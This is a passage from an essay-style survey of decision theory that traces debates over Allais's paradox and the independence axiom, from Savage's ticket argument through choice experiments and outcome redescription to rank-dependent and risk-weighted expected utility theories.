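Later economists mostly treated Allais's problems as evidence about how people behave. Mongin shows from the proceedings of the 1952 Paris conference that people's actual behaviour was hardly in dispute there. Samuelson, by then a committed defender of the axiom, told the conference that expected utility was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of real behaviour. Allais wanted to know whether a rational person should follow expected utility.

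By Allais's own definition, a rational person ranks her options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects stochastic dominance. The investor meets all three conditions, which shows that they don't entail expected utility. But a defender of expected utility can reply that a short list of requirements begs the question as much as a long one. This may be why, as Mongin conjectures, Allais added what he called an experimental definition of rationality, which looks at how people choose when we have other grounds to consider them rational. The paradox is part of his argument from this second definition.

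Allais gave two reasons for the choices. The first is that certainty matters to a very prudent person. She may refuse to exchange a guaranteed fortune for a gamble that could leave her with nothing, but once she is likely to get nothing anyway, she may as well try for the larger prize. The second is that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so it is a mistake to value them separately. In both problems, the riskier option moves one percentage point of probability from $1 million to nothing and ten points from $1 million to $5 million. Under expected utility theory, these shifts have the same value wherever they occur. Allais's prudent person values them differently in the two problems, because the chance of nothing rises from 0 to 1 per cent in problem 1 and from 89 to 90 per cent in problem 2.

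The appeal to complementary chances also applies where no option is certain. Mongin thinks Allais weakened his own position by relying mostly on certainty. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the numbers systematically and found that people still violate expected utility when a suitable uncertain lottery replaces the sure prize. Certainty therefore cannot fully explain the violations.

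Neither reason gives a defender of the axiom grounds for changing sides, because both assume that the rest of a lottery can affect the value of a part. They do show that someone can make these choices without miscalculating. (A defender may also say that getting nothing after turning down a sure million includes disappointment and is therefore a different outcome.)

### Savage's tickets

During the 1952 conference, but outside the sessions, Allais put one or more such problems to Savage, whose answers violated his own theory. In his 1954 book, Savage discussed a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million and admitted that he still felt drawn to his first choices. He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The table applies his method to the prizes of $1 million and $5 million.

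| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Three-way gamble | Nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 11 per cent chance | $1M | $1M | Nothing |
| 10 per cent chance | Nothing | $5M | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, the choice within each problem makes no difference. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which the two problems are identical. In both, the choice was between the smaller prize for certain and ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He found that he preferred the smaller prize for certain, so he kept the sure prize in problem 1 and, in problem 2, switched from the 10 per cent chance of the larger prize to the 11 per cent chance of the smaller one. He wrote that by reversing this preference "I have corrected an error".

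It is not obvious how a preference can be an error. In Caltech's *mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen explains that economists infer what people like from what they choose, so telling someone who picked apples that she really prefers oranges "sounds crazy". Savage thought that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one important sense but can be in a subtler one. A natural reading of the subtler sense is that a choice is a mistake if the person would give it up once she understood what it commits her to.

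The ticket table can reveal a mistake of this kind. Someone who compares percentages may not notice that the two problems differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and she may be glad to learn it. But Savage then ignored those tickets because they pay the same under both options in each problem, and this step is the sure-thing principle itself. Allais's prudent person can read the table correctly and still find the argument circular, because to her tickets 12 to 100 matter: they determine whether the million is guaranteed.

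One could also push people the other way with a table that lists only the chance of ending up with nothing, which is 0 or 1 per cent in problem 1 and 89 or 90 per cent in problem 2. Someone who had chosen as Savage recommends might see those figures and decide she had overlooked the value of a guarantee. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, calls an expected-utility analysis "merely an argument", which may or may not be cogent and which competes with others. On this view, Savage was persuaded by one way of looking at the problem. His change of mind corrected an error only if the sure-thing principle is true, and it is weak evidence for the principle because he had already built a theory on it.

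### How robust the pattern is

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 but published figures only in 1979. He analysed 101 responses and reported that 46 per cent violated expected utility in his main problem. Mongin compares five later studies, from 1968 to 1979, in which between 27 and 61 per cent of subjects violated it. The highest figure comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose their numbers carefully. They asked subjects to choose between 2,400 shekels for sure and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most of the other results lie between 27 and 42 per cent.

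The violations also run mostly in the direction Allais predicted. Starmer observes that no theory predicts everyone's behaviour, and that one could tolerate departures if they were equally common in both directions. A consistent direction suggests that the violations have a cause other than carelessness.

The effect depends on how experimenters set up the problem. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, report that it may not appear when the prizes are small, and that it can vanish when every prize rises by the same large amount, so that nobody can end up with nothing. MacCrimmon and Larsson, however, found that the relative size of the prizes mattered, not the absolute size. The 2023 paper also says that most people obey expected utility when they see the lotteries laid out as in Savage's table. This result supports Savage's view if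 the table makes people see something they had missed, but it would also occur if the table merely drew their attention away from the guarantee.

Initial choices alone cannot decide between these explanations, and they may involve little reasoning. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports an experiment in which humans and monkeys faced matching payoffs. Both species violated independence over a broad range of probabilities, and some of the humans' violations correlated with the monkeys'. The monkeys' violations cannot have come from considering Allais's arguments. To learn whether people stand by their choices, experimenters have to ask them to reconsider.

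### Showing people the arguments

MacCrimmon tried this first, in 1968, with a few dozen businesspeople. He gave them choices designed to provoke violations of several principles, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and her colleague John Rehbeck later counted this among the experiments in which people often revised towards the axioms. But executives may change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert explains why those answers are inconsistent.

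In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 subjects Allais's own problem with imaginary money. Subjects who had violated the axiom then read an argument for Savage's position, and those who had obeyed it read one for Allais's. Few changed their minds, and violation was still the most common pattern. The result became famous as evidence that people knowingly reject the axiom, though 29 hypothetical answers are weak evidence for that.

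Fifty years later, economists at the University of Osnabrück published a repeat of the experiment with 147 subjects and real payments. They showed the lotteries as numbered tickets, much as Savage had. At first 87 subjects obeyed the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. About half of the violators made Allais's choices and half made the opposite ones, which looks like noise. After reading the arguments, 61 subjects violated the principle, but now 50 of them made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

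Both arguments changed many individuals' minds. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to obeying the principle, half of them from the reverse pattern, which nobody defends. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 switched from obeying the principle to his choices. The experimenters concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because only 16 people switched from his choices to obeying the principle. However, fewer than half as many people had started with Allais's choices as had started by obeying the principle, so Savage's argument won over at least as large a share of the people it could have won over. Many people kept Allais's choices after reading Savage's argument, while most of those who had started with the reverse pattern gave it up.

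### Asking people which axioms they want

An argument about one problem does not show whether a person accepts the axiom in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked about the axiom before showing any lotteries. They explained six rules, including independence, to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, a subject decided whether to have it applied to a later choice or to make that choice herself, with real money at stake. She then chose among lotteries that tended to produce violations. Wherever her choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, she saw the two side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

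To check that people were not simply agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of independence is the absurd rule that if you prefer A to B, you must prefer BpC to ApC. In the laboratory, 83 per cent selected independence and 14 per cent selected its opposite. Yet 75 per cent of those who selected independence later violated it at least once. In a shorter online version with 500 participants, which dealt mainly with independence, 75 per cent selected it and 25 per cent selected the opposite.

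The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, as a percentage of all such conflicts.

| Response | Independence, lab (96 conflicts) | Opposite rule, lab (29) | Independence, online (471) | Opposite rule, online (216) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict in place | 47 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Dropped the rule | 16 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 34 | 24 | 31 | 31 |
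| Made changes but still broke the rule | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim that this holds in general. The evidence for independence is weaker. In the laboratory, people still revised their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, but most commonly they did nothing. Online, those who had selected the absurd opposite rule revised their choices to fit it just as often as those who had selected independence. So some people will revise their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted, and a revision alone does not show that they see the rule's merit. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported changing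 all of them back to what the rule would pick. This person may have been using the rule as a tie-breaker.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, provides further evidence for Savage's side. The researchers asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the axioms better. The students never saw an axiom, so they cannot have been deferring to one. But the researchers presented the students' original answers as inconsistent and gave no argument for keeping them.

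Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let all 237 subjects in the main experiment review all their choices, whether or not they had selected the rule. The experiment included *branch independence* but not independence itself. Branch independence requires that if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both lotteries does not change the preference between them. It follows from independence, and Allais's choices violate it, since the shared 89 per cent chance pays $1 million in one problem and nothing in the other.

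In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, 40 per cent violated branch independence and only 40 per cent selected it, compared with 82 per cent who selected it in Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and choosing in line with it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, 91 per cent were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment produced only 22 conflicts with branch independence. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 55 per cent of them and never simply dropped the rule.

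Part of this gap comes from how each experiment counts people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected the rule. Herweg and colleagues also include people who had not, and count any of them who broke the rule and then changed nothing as intentional violators. These people may have thought the rule over and rejected it, but they may also have failed to understand it or preferred to make their own choices. When Herweg and colleagues count only people who had selected branch independence at the start, the share of intentional violations falls from 91 to 62.5 per cent, which is not significantly different from half.

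The difference in initial support, 40 against 82 per cent, is harder to explain away, and suggests that people's approval of an abstract axiom depends heavily on how it is presented. Savage's table does not seem to settle the matter either. Herweg and colleagues showed some subjects the lotteries in a similar layout, with a column for each group of numbers, and many still violated branch independence. A replication of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, with 451 participants, again found that people want to follow standard axioms, but it focused mainly on a different axiom.

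### Whether reflection is evidence of rationality

At the Paris conference Savage described his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Experiments can test this claim. Taken literally it is false, because some people who have read the argument for the sure-thing principle still choose as Allais did, even with money at stake. Defenders of independence therefore cannot base their case on everyone accepting the axiom after thinking about it.

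Independence could still be a requirement of reason even if people stand by choices that violate it. Hardly anybody thinks it reasonable to turn down a better chance of more money, yet people also stand by choices that violate stochastic dominance. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 90 per cent of subjects selected dominance as a rule to follow, and 85 per cent of those violated it at least once. They left 49 per cent of these violations in place and corrected only 29 per cent, a worse record than for independence. If standing by a choice refuted an axiom, the case against dominance would be stronger than the case against independence. The better explanation is that people did not see why their choices broke the rule. When Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 subjects a layout that made it obvious which lottery was better, nobody violated dominance, but 47 per cent still violated branch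 independence. This favours Allais, although the layout did not make branch independence comparably easy to check.

Allais proposed giving more weight to people who show good judgement in other ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online data allow a rough version of this test, because participants also answered ten questions that measure whether people stop to think rather than give a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent, which is not a significant difference. So the more reflective participants did not clearly side with the axiom or against it, and being good at trick questions is not the same as being good at judging risks.

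How much this matters depends on what rationality is. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a subjective standard, which Herweg and colleagues adopt: a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after someone explained the axiom and showed her how she broke it. By this standard, the same choice can be irrational for one person and not for another. Savage was irrational until he revised his choice, but someone who understands the ticket table and keeps her original choices is not irrational. If independence is instead a requirement on everyone, people's considered judgements are at best evidence for it, as mathematicians' intuitions can be evidence for a conjecture. The people who have thought hardest about Allais's problems, including Allais and Savage, disagree about them, so this evidence is weak either way. To show that someone who keeps her choices is wrong, a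 defender of the axiom would need a premise that that person accepts for her own reasons.

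## From 1967: fairness, regret and what counts as an outcome

Allais's problems concern a person's own money. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a choice about other people in which violating the axiom looks like ordinary fairness. He was replying to John Harsanyi, who had argued that if a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and respect its members' unanimous preferences, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond imagined two people and two policies. Under the first policy, one person gets a utility of 1 for certain and the other gets 0. Under the second, a fair coin toss determines who gets 1 and who gets 0. The total is always 1, so a sum with equal weights ranks the policies equally. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives both people a chance.

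He accepted the sure-thing principle when a person chooses for herself. He thought she may reasonably care only about how things turn out, while a society also cares about how it decides.

### A treat for two children

In 1989 another economist, Mark Machina, applied the idea to one person's preferences. A parent has two children and one indivisible treat, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either child. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the children are called Abbie and Ben, and the parent tosses the coin whatever she decides, which makes the options easy to compare.

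| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie gets it | Abbie gets it |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it |
| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it |

Let A be "Abbie gets the treat" and B be "Ben gets the treat". The violation then takes three steps:

1. By reduction, giving the treat to Abbie is an even mix of A with A, and the toss is an even mix of B with A. The parent prefers the toss, so by independence she must prefer B to A.
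2. Giving it to Ben is an even mix of B with B, and the toss is an even mix of A with B. She prefers the toss here too, so she must prefer A to B.
3. She cannot prefer each to the other.

In terms of utility, the toss is worth the average of u(A) and u(B), and an average cannot be higher than both numbers.

The case is also a problem for critics of the axiom. In the textbook's version, the mother would slightly rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie. Giving it to Ben then stochastically dominates the toss, because it guarantees the better result, but she prefers to toss. Allais counted respect for stochastic dominance as part of rationality, so he could not defend her just by rejecting independence. He would also have to say that the table leaves something out.

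### Describing the outcome more fully

The table leaves out how the child came to get the treat. To a parent who cares about fairness, "Ben gets it by a fair toss" and "Ben gets it because I picked him" are different outcomes. Suppose she values picking Abbie at 5 and picking Ben at 6, but a fair-toss win for Abbie at 7 and for Ben at 8. The toss is then worth 7.5, more than either direct gift, so she maximises expected utility by tossing the coin. Independence no longer applies to her choice, because the toss is not a mixture of the two direct gifts.

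This is the standard defence of the axiom against such examples. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) report in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that the philosopher Richard Bradley largely endorses this defence for both Allais's and Ellsberg's problems.

The defence is most convincing when the missing part is tangible. *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, a LessWrong post, argues that uncertainty is a disadvantage because information has value. In its example, someone may prefer a laptop to a trip to Iceland, but prefer a coin flip between trips to Ecuador and Iceland to a coin flip between the Ecuador trip and the laptop, because if both prizes are trips she can safely book time off work now.

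She need not be violating the axiom. Suppose that Ecuador is worth 10 to her and Iceland 5 if she has booked time off, and that the laptop is worth 6. Ecuador without time off is worth only 4, and booking time off she doesn't need lowers her utility by 3. If the prizes are Ecuador and Iceland, she books time off and her expected utility is 7.5. If they are Ecuador and the laptop, her expected utility is 6.5 if she books and 5 if she doesn't. She maximises expected utility throughout, and seems to violate independence only if we describe the outcomes as the three prizes and leave out whether she booked time off. If she learned the result at once, the gamble between Ecuador and the laptop would be worth 8, and she would prefer it to the gamble between Ecuador and Iceland.

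People do feel disappointment, though it is less tangible. Someone who turns down Allais's sure million and gets nothing may feel much worse than someone who was likely to get nothing anyway. To explain Allais's choices, however, the disappointment has to be severe. Suppose getting nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.2. The 10 per cent chance of $5million is then better than the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, by 0.12 to 0.11. The three-way gamble is worth 1.01 before subtracting anything for disappointment, which has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring. So she prefers the sure million only if disappointment lowers the value of getting nothing by more than 1, which is the whole difference between getting a million and getting nothing. If $5 million is worth 1.5, disappointment has to lower it by more than 4. Some people may feel that strongly, but it is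 doubtful that everyone who makes Allais's choices does.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also describes a case in which nobody feels anything about the result. You choose near the end of your life, the draw takes place after your death, and the money goes to your children, who never hear about the lottery. You might still choose as Allais did. The textbook's solution is to count the fact that you took an avoidable risk as part of the outcome. This saves the axiom again, but the outcome now includes a fact about the gamble as well as its result.

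### Regret and disappointment as theories

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that people usually leave these redescriptions incomplete. Someone who can regret turning down a sure $1 million can also regret taking it, if she learns that the gamble would have paid $5 million. Baccelli and Mongin therefore use economists' formal theories of regret and disappointment to describe every outcome consistently.

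Regret, in these theories, compares what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same draw. In Savage's ticket table, the riskier option causes regret on ticket 1, where it pays nothing and the safer option pays $1 million. The safer option causes regret on tickets 2 to 11, where it misses out on $5 million. On the remaining tickets both options pay the same. All of this holds in both of Allais's problems, so a person who wants to avoid regret should choose the same way in both, and regret cannot explain his choices. (One theory of regret does produce them, but only by assuming that each lottery has its own separate draw.)

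Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what the same lottery could have paid on another draw, and this does distinguish the two problems. Suppose any result below a lottery's average payout reduces utility by 0.1, and $5 million again has a utility of 1.2.

| Option | Average payout | Chance of a result below average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | 0% | 1 |
| Three-way gamble | $1.39 million | 90% | 0.92 |
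| 11 per cent chance | $0.11 million | 89% | 0.021 |
| 10 per cent chance | $0.5 million | 90% | 0.03 |

A person with these values makes Allais's choices. (In Baccelli and Mongin's own example, the person judges each lottery by its worst result, which in problem 2 would favour the 11 per cent chance.) But changing what tickets 12 to 100 pay changes the average and, with it, the value of the prizes on the other tickets. The sure-thing principle forbids this. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a fully developed theory can keep the principle or produce Allais's choices, but not both.

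A defender can correctly answer that the principle still holds if "nothing" and "nothing, when the average was $1.39 million" count as different outcomes. But then any change to tickets 12 to 100 that shifts the average also changes the outcomes on the other tickets. The principle covers only cases where those outcomes stay the same, so it no longer applies to such a change.

### What unlimited redescription costs

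If we may add anything we like to the description of an outcome, no choice can violate the axiom. The investor, who judges a lottery by its average and its spread, feels no disappointment, but we could still label each of her prizes with the lottery it came from. No two of her lotteries would then share an outcome, so independence would never apply to her choices.

Decision theorists noticed this problem early. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero" and Tversky's 1975 warning that without constraints the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

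*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only in combination with other assumptions. We can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win, and then check whether their moves fit the theory. A similar reply works for the axiom as a requirement of reason, because independence rules out some choices once we know what a person cares about. A parent who cares only about which child gets the treat, and still insists on tossing the coin, violates it. But if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, we can never tell from her choices alone that she has violated it.

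Redescription has a more serious drawback, which the textbook acknowledges. It protects independence but undermines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which made independence important. The theorem is about preferences over all lotteries on a set of outcomes. Suppose two of the outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance" and "Ben gets the treat, and not by chance". An even lottery between them would be a chance process whose result did not come about by chance. That is logically impossible, and we can hardly expect the parent to have a view on how good it would be. So either completeness or most of the other axioms become implausible. The method of measuring utility also fails, because it requires people to compare outcomes with lotteries of this kind.

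Schwarz suggests on his blog that he would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. The disappointment table is an example of such a constraint, since it sets how much a below-average result reduces utility. In such a theory, the constraint rules out some choices, and independence contributes very little to this.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

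The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different if and only if a rational person could prefer one to the other because of how they differ. Gustafsson has a similar rule, that outcomes count as the same if and only if reason requires a person to be indifferent between them. The two rules differ only if some outcomes are so unlike each other that reason forbids ranking them. Broome's rule would treat such outcomes as the same, because no rational person could prefer either one, while Gustafsson's would treat them as different.

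Both rules let the parent include the fairness of the toss in the outcome if a rational person can care about fairness, which hardly anyone denies. They don't let her include the day of the week just to excuse an odd choice.

Defenders of the axiom need a rule like this as much as their critics do. Otherwise a person with circular preferences could escape a money pump by saying that she minds ending up with "A and a penny less, when I could have kept A" more than simply having A and a penny less. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about the lost opportunity for its own sake, because it is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of decision would not do.

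Gustafsson also answers a problem like that of the impossible lotteries. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to refuse. "Staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" can never be an option alongside mountaineering, so no real choice could reveal how she compares the two. Gustafsson says that she may rationally care about cowardice, so the outcome is "staying at home without being a coward". That could be an option alongside mountaineering, for instance if she had a sprained ankle. The same approach does not help the parent, because an even lottery between "Abbie gets the treat unfairly" and "Ben gets the treat unfairly" gives both children a fair chance, so neither result would be unfair.

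Both rules also raise a problem of circularity, because to apply them we have to know which preferences are rational before we can say whether someone has violated the axiom. Often we can know this without taking a view on independence. Disappointment is unpleasant, wasted time off is a loss, and people cared about fairness long before anyone stated the axiom. In these cases applying the rules is not circular, and they show that the parent has done nothing wrong.

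Using independence to judge the investor is circular. She cares about how the chances in a whole lottery fit together, but she doesn't think getting nothing from one lottery is worse than getting nothing from another. So both rules treat her outcomes as the same, and she violates independence. To conclude that she is irrational, we would already need to know that it is irrational to care about the shape of a whole lottery, which is the point in dispute. If we decide instead that she may care about it, and we write it into the outcomes, she satisfies the axiom trivially. In both cases, whether we call her irrational depends on a prior judgement about the shape of lotteries, to which the axiom adds nothing.

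One could avoid such judgements by treating outcomes as different whenever the person prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best of the proposed rules, partly because of the philosopher James Dreier's objection to Broome's rule that the existence of a respectable reason for a choice does not show that the person choosing had that reason. But the preference-based rule is hard to apply. People who choose as Allais did can say that they would have regretted the gamble, but they may not understand the question whether two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes. The rule also forbids very little, because a person with strange enough preferences can excuse almost any choice.

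### Preferences too weak to matter

A different defence leaves the outcomes as they are. *On The Independence Axiom* summarises a LessWrong post from 2010 by a writer called Academian, about a parent with a car to give to one of two children. Academian interprets "preference" in the theory as strong preference in a given context. If the theory treats the parent as indifferent between the son, the daughter and a coin toss, this means only that she would not sacrifice any probability of the weightier outcomes at stake in order to toss the coin. She may still like the toss better in a weaker sense. (Benja Fallenstein, in a LessWrong post of 2012, dealt with the same example by redescription.)

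Academian's reading works well if independence is only a useful approximation, but less well if it is a requirement of reason. People accept a tiny risk of death to pick up $10, so a parent who cares at all about fairness would presumably accept some tiny risk to be fair. Her preference for the toss then counts as a preference in Academian's strong sense, and she violates the axiom slightly.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that the defence covers only slight violations. Its counterexample is someone who takes the riskier of two gambles when the common prize is ten million euros and the safer one when it is five euros. This preference isn't faint, and the investor's preferences follow a similar pattern. A reader of the essay pointed out that people who make Allais's choices do the reverse, playing safe when the common prize is a million and taking the risk when it is nothing. So the essay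 can't defend Allais's choices on the grounds that a good common prize makes risk easier to bear. The essay's objection to Academian still holds, because the choice in Allais's problems is itself about the weighty outcomes.

### The exchange with Thornley

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on the same essay, used redescription to reject its argument from Allais. Allais's choices can be rational, Thornley wrote, if getting nothing would be extra disappointing when there was only a 1 per cent chance of it. But getting nothing with extra disappointment is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so the choices don't violate independence.

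The essay's author replied that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If a suitable feeling can explain away every violation, no one can use the axiom to show that a choice is irrational. In a note added to the essay, the author distinguishes two versions of the axiom. In the abstract version, outcomes can include anything, and the axiom is true by definition. In the applied version, outcomes are tangible things such as money or years of life, and Allais's choices violate the axiom. The author says the essay argues only against the applied version.

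These two versions leave out the position Broome and Gustafsson defend, on which outcomes include whatever a rational person may care about and nothing else. Few philosophers who think reason requires independence have the applied version in mind, so refuting that version does not refute them. Thornley's point is also limited, because it shows only that Allais's choices can be consistent with the axiom, and whether a particular person's choices are depends on her reasons.

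Another reader suggested testing this by giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received, so that she could not be disappointed by the result. Nobody in the discussion knew of such a study, but one participant said they would still take the sure million for the charity in the first problem and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second, because the charity needed the money so badly. That need cannot be the whole explanation, because no assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices. If the participant stood by both choices after seeing this, no fuller description of how much good the money does would reconcile the choices with independence.

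## From 1982: theories of rational choice without the axiom

We can make room for Allais's choices by redescribing the outcomes or by changing the rule for combining them. By the end of the 1980s, economists had proposed many alternative rules. Most keep transitivity and stochastic dominance but replace independence with a weaker condition. Their inventors mostly wanted to describe how people behave, but philosophers have since defended two of the rules as rationally permissible.

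### Smooth preferences

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, started from experiments suggesting that people systematically violate independence. If they do, a large part of the economics of choice under uncertainty rests on a false assumption. Machina showed that much of it does not need the axiom if preferences are *smooth*, meaning that the value of a lottery changes gradually as its probabilities change.

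The investor who values a lottery at the average of the lower result in two independent plays has smooth preferences. A chance p of £100, and otherwise nothing, is worth p² × £100 to her, because the lower result is £100 only if both plays win. One extra percentage point is worth 1p to her if she starts with no chance, £1.01 if she starts with an even chance, and £1.99 if it raises her chance from 99 per cent to certainty. Under expected utility all three would be worth the same. But near any one lottery the value of a percentage point hardly changes. Just below an even chance it is £0.99, and just above it is £1.01. For small changes around that lottery, she therefore chooses almost exactly like someone who maximises expected utility with a utility function specific to that lottery, which Machina called a *local* utility function.

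Many standard results then carry over. If all of a person's local utility functions rise with money, she respects stochastic dominance. If, in all of them, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, she dislikes any increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged. Machina also suggested that the local functions show more risk aversion as lotteries get better, a pattern that covers both of Allais's problems. In Marschak's triangle, the lines that connect equally good lotteries then fan out instead of running parallel.

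This work concerns independence as a hypothesis about behaviour. There is little reason to think that rationality requires smoothness, and Machina's argument does not depend on that claim.

### Betweenness and rank

Other rival theories keep part of the axiom. A weaker condition called *betweenness* dates from 1944. It requires that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them, and that someone indifferent between the two also be indifferent between either one and a mixture of them. In the mid-1980s the economist Eddie Dekel showed what follows if betweenness replaces independence. The resulting theory allows Allais's choices.

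*Rank-dependent* theories, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, keep independence only where the options' payoffs put the possible states in the same order from worst to best. Savage's ticket table shows how this allows Allais's choices. In problem 1, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, so ticket 1, on which the gamble pays nothing, is the single worst ticket. In problem 2, tickets 12 to 100 also pay nothing, so ticket 1 ties with 89 others for worst. Since the ranking has changed, the preference may change too. But suppose tickets 12 to 100 paid $5 million under both options, and that payoff rose to $10 million. No ticket would overtake another, so the preference would have to stay the same.

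Kahneman and Tversky adopted rank-dependence in the 1992 version of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak defended a rank-dependent theory as a norm. Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) explains it with a choice between a dull, stable job (utility 4) and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (utility 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's.

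The same total can be built up in layers. The start-up guarantees a utility of 1. It gives an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Adding these layers, each multiplied by its probability, again gives 4.01. Buchak's theory lets a person multiply each layer by a function r of its probability instead:

REU(L) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

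The utilities of the possible results, from worst to best, are u₁ to uₙ, and P₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as the second-worst result, and so on. The *risk function* r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², layers that are not guaranteed count for less, the start-up is worth 3.10, and the person takes the job. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth 4.88.

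The investor's rule is a special case of Buchak's, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, because the chance that two independent plays both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

For Allais's problems, Buchak uses the same risk function and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
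| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Three-way gamble | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 11 per cent chance | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| 10 per cent chance | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |

With these utilities, someone who maximises expected utility takes the riskier option in both problems. Buchak's chooser takes the sure million in problem 1 and the 10 per cent chance in problem 2, as Allais's subjects did. With r(p) = p², these choices stay the same as long as the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million.

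However, this risk function does not explain Allais's simpler problem. Someone who squares probabilities and prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 will also prefer a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, because the two pairs of probabilities have the same ratio and still do after squaring. A milder function, the average of p and p², can produce both patterns, but it produces the one in the million-dollar problems only if $5 million is worth between 1.11 and 1.27 times as much as $1 million.

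### What reason leaves open

Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preference, as Ahmed observes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, but claims that other ways of choosing are rational too. Buchak does not say that people ought to avoid risk.

Buchak's argument is about how people choose means to their ends. A person's utilities represent what she wants, and her probabilities represent how likely she thinks each result is. She still has to decide how far a good chance of something better makes up for a worse guaranteed minimum, and neither her goals nor her evidence settles this. Expected utility theory weights every layer by its probability, but Buchak regards this as one attitude to risk among several. On this view, rationality does not determine exactly how much the worst case should count, just as it does not determine whether someone should prefer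 Cardiff to Bangkok.

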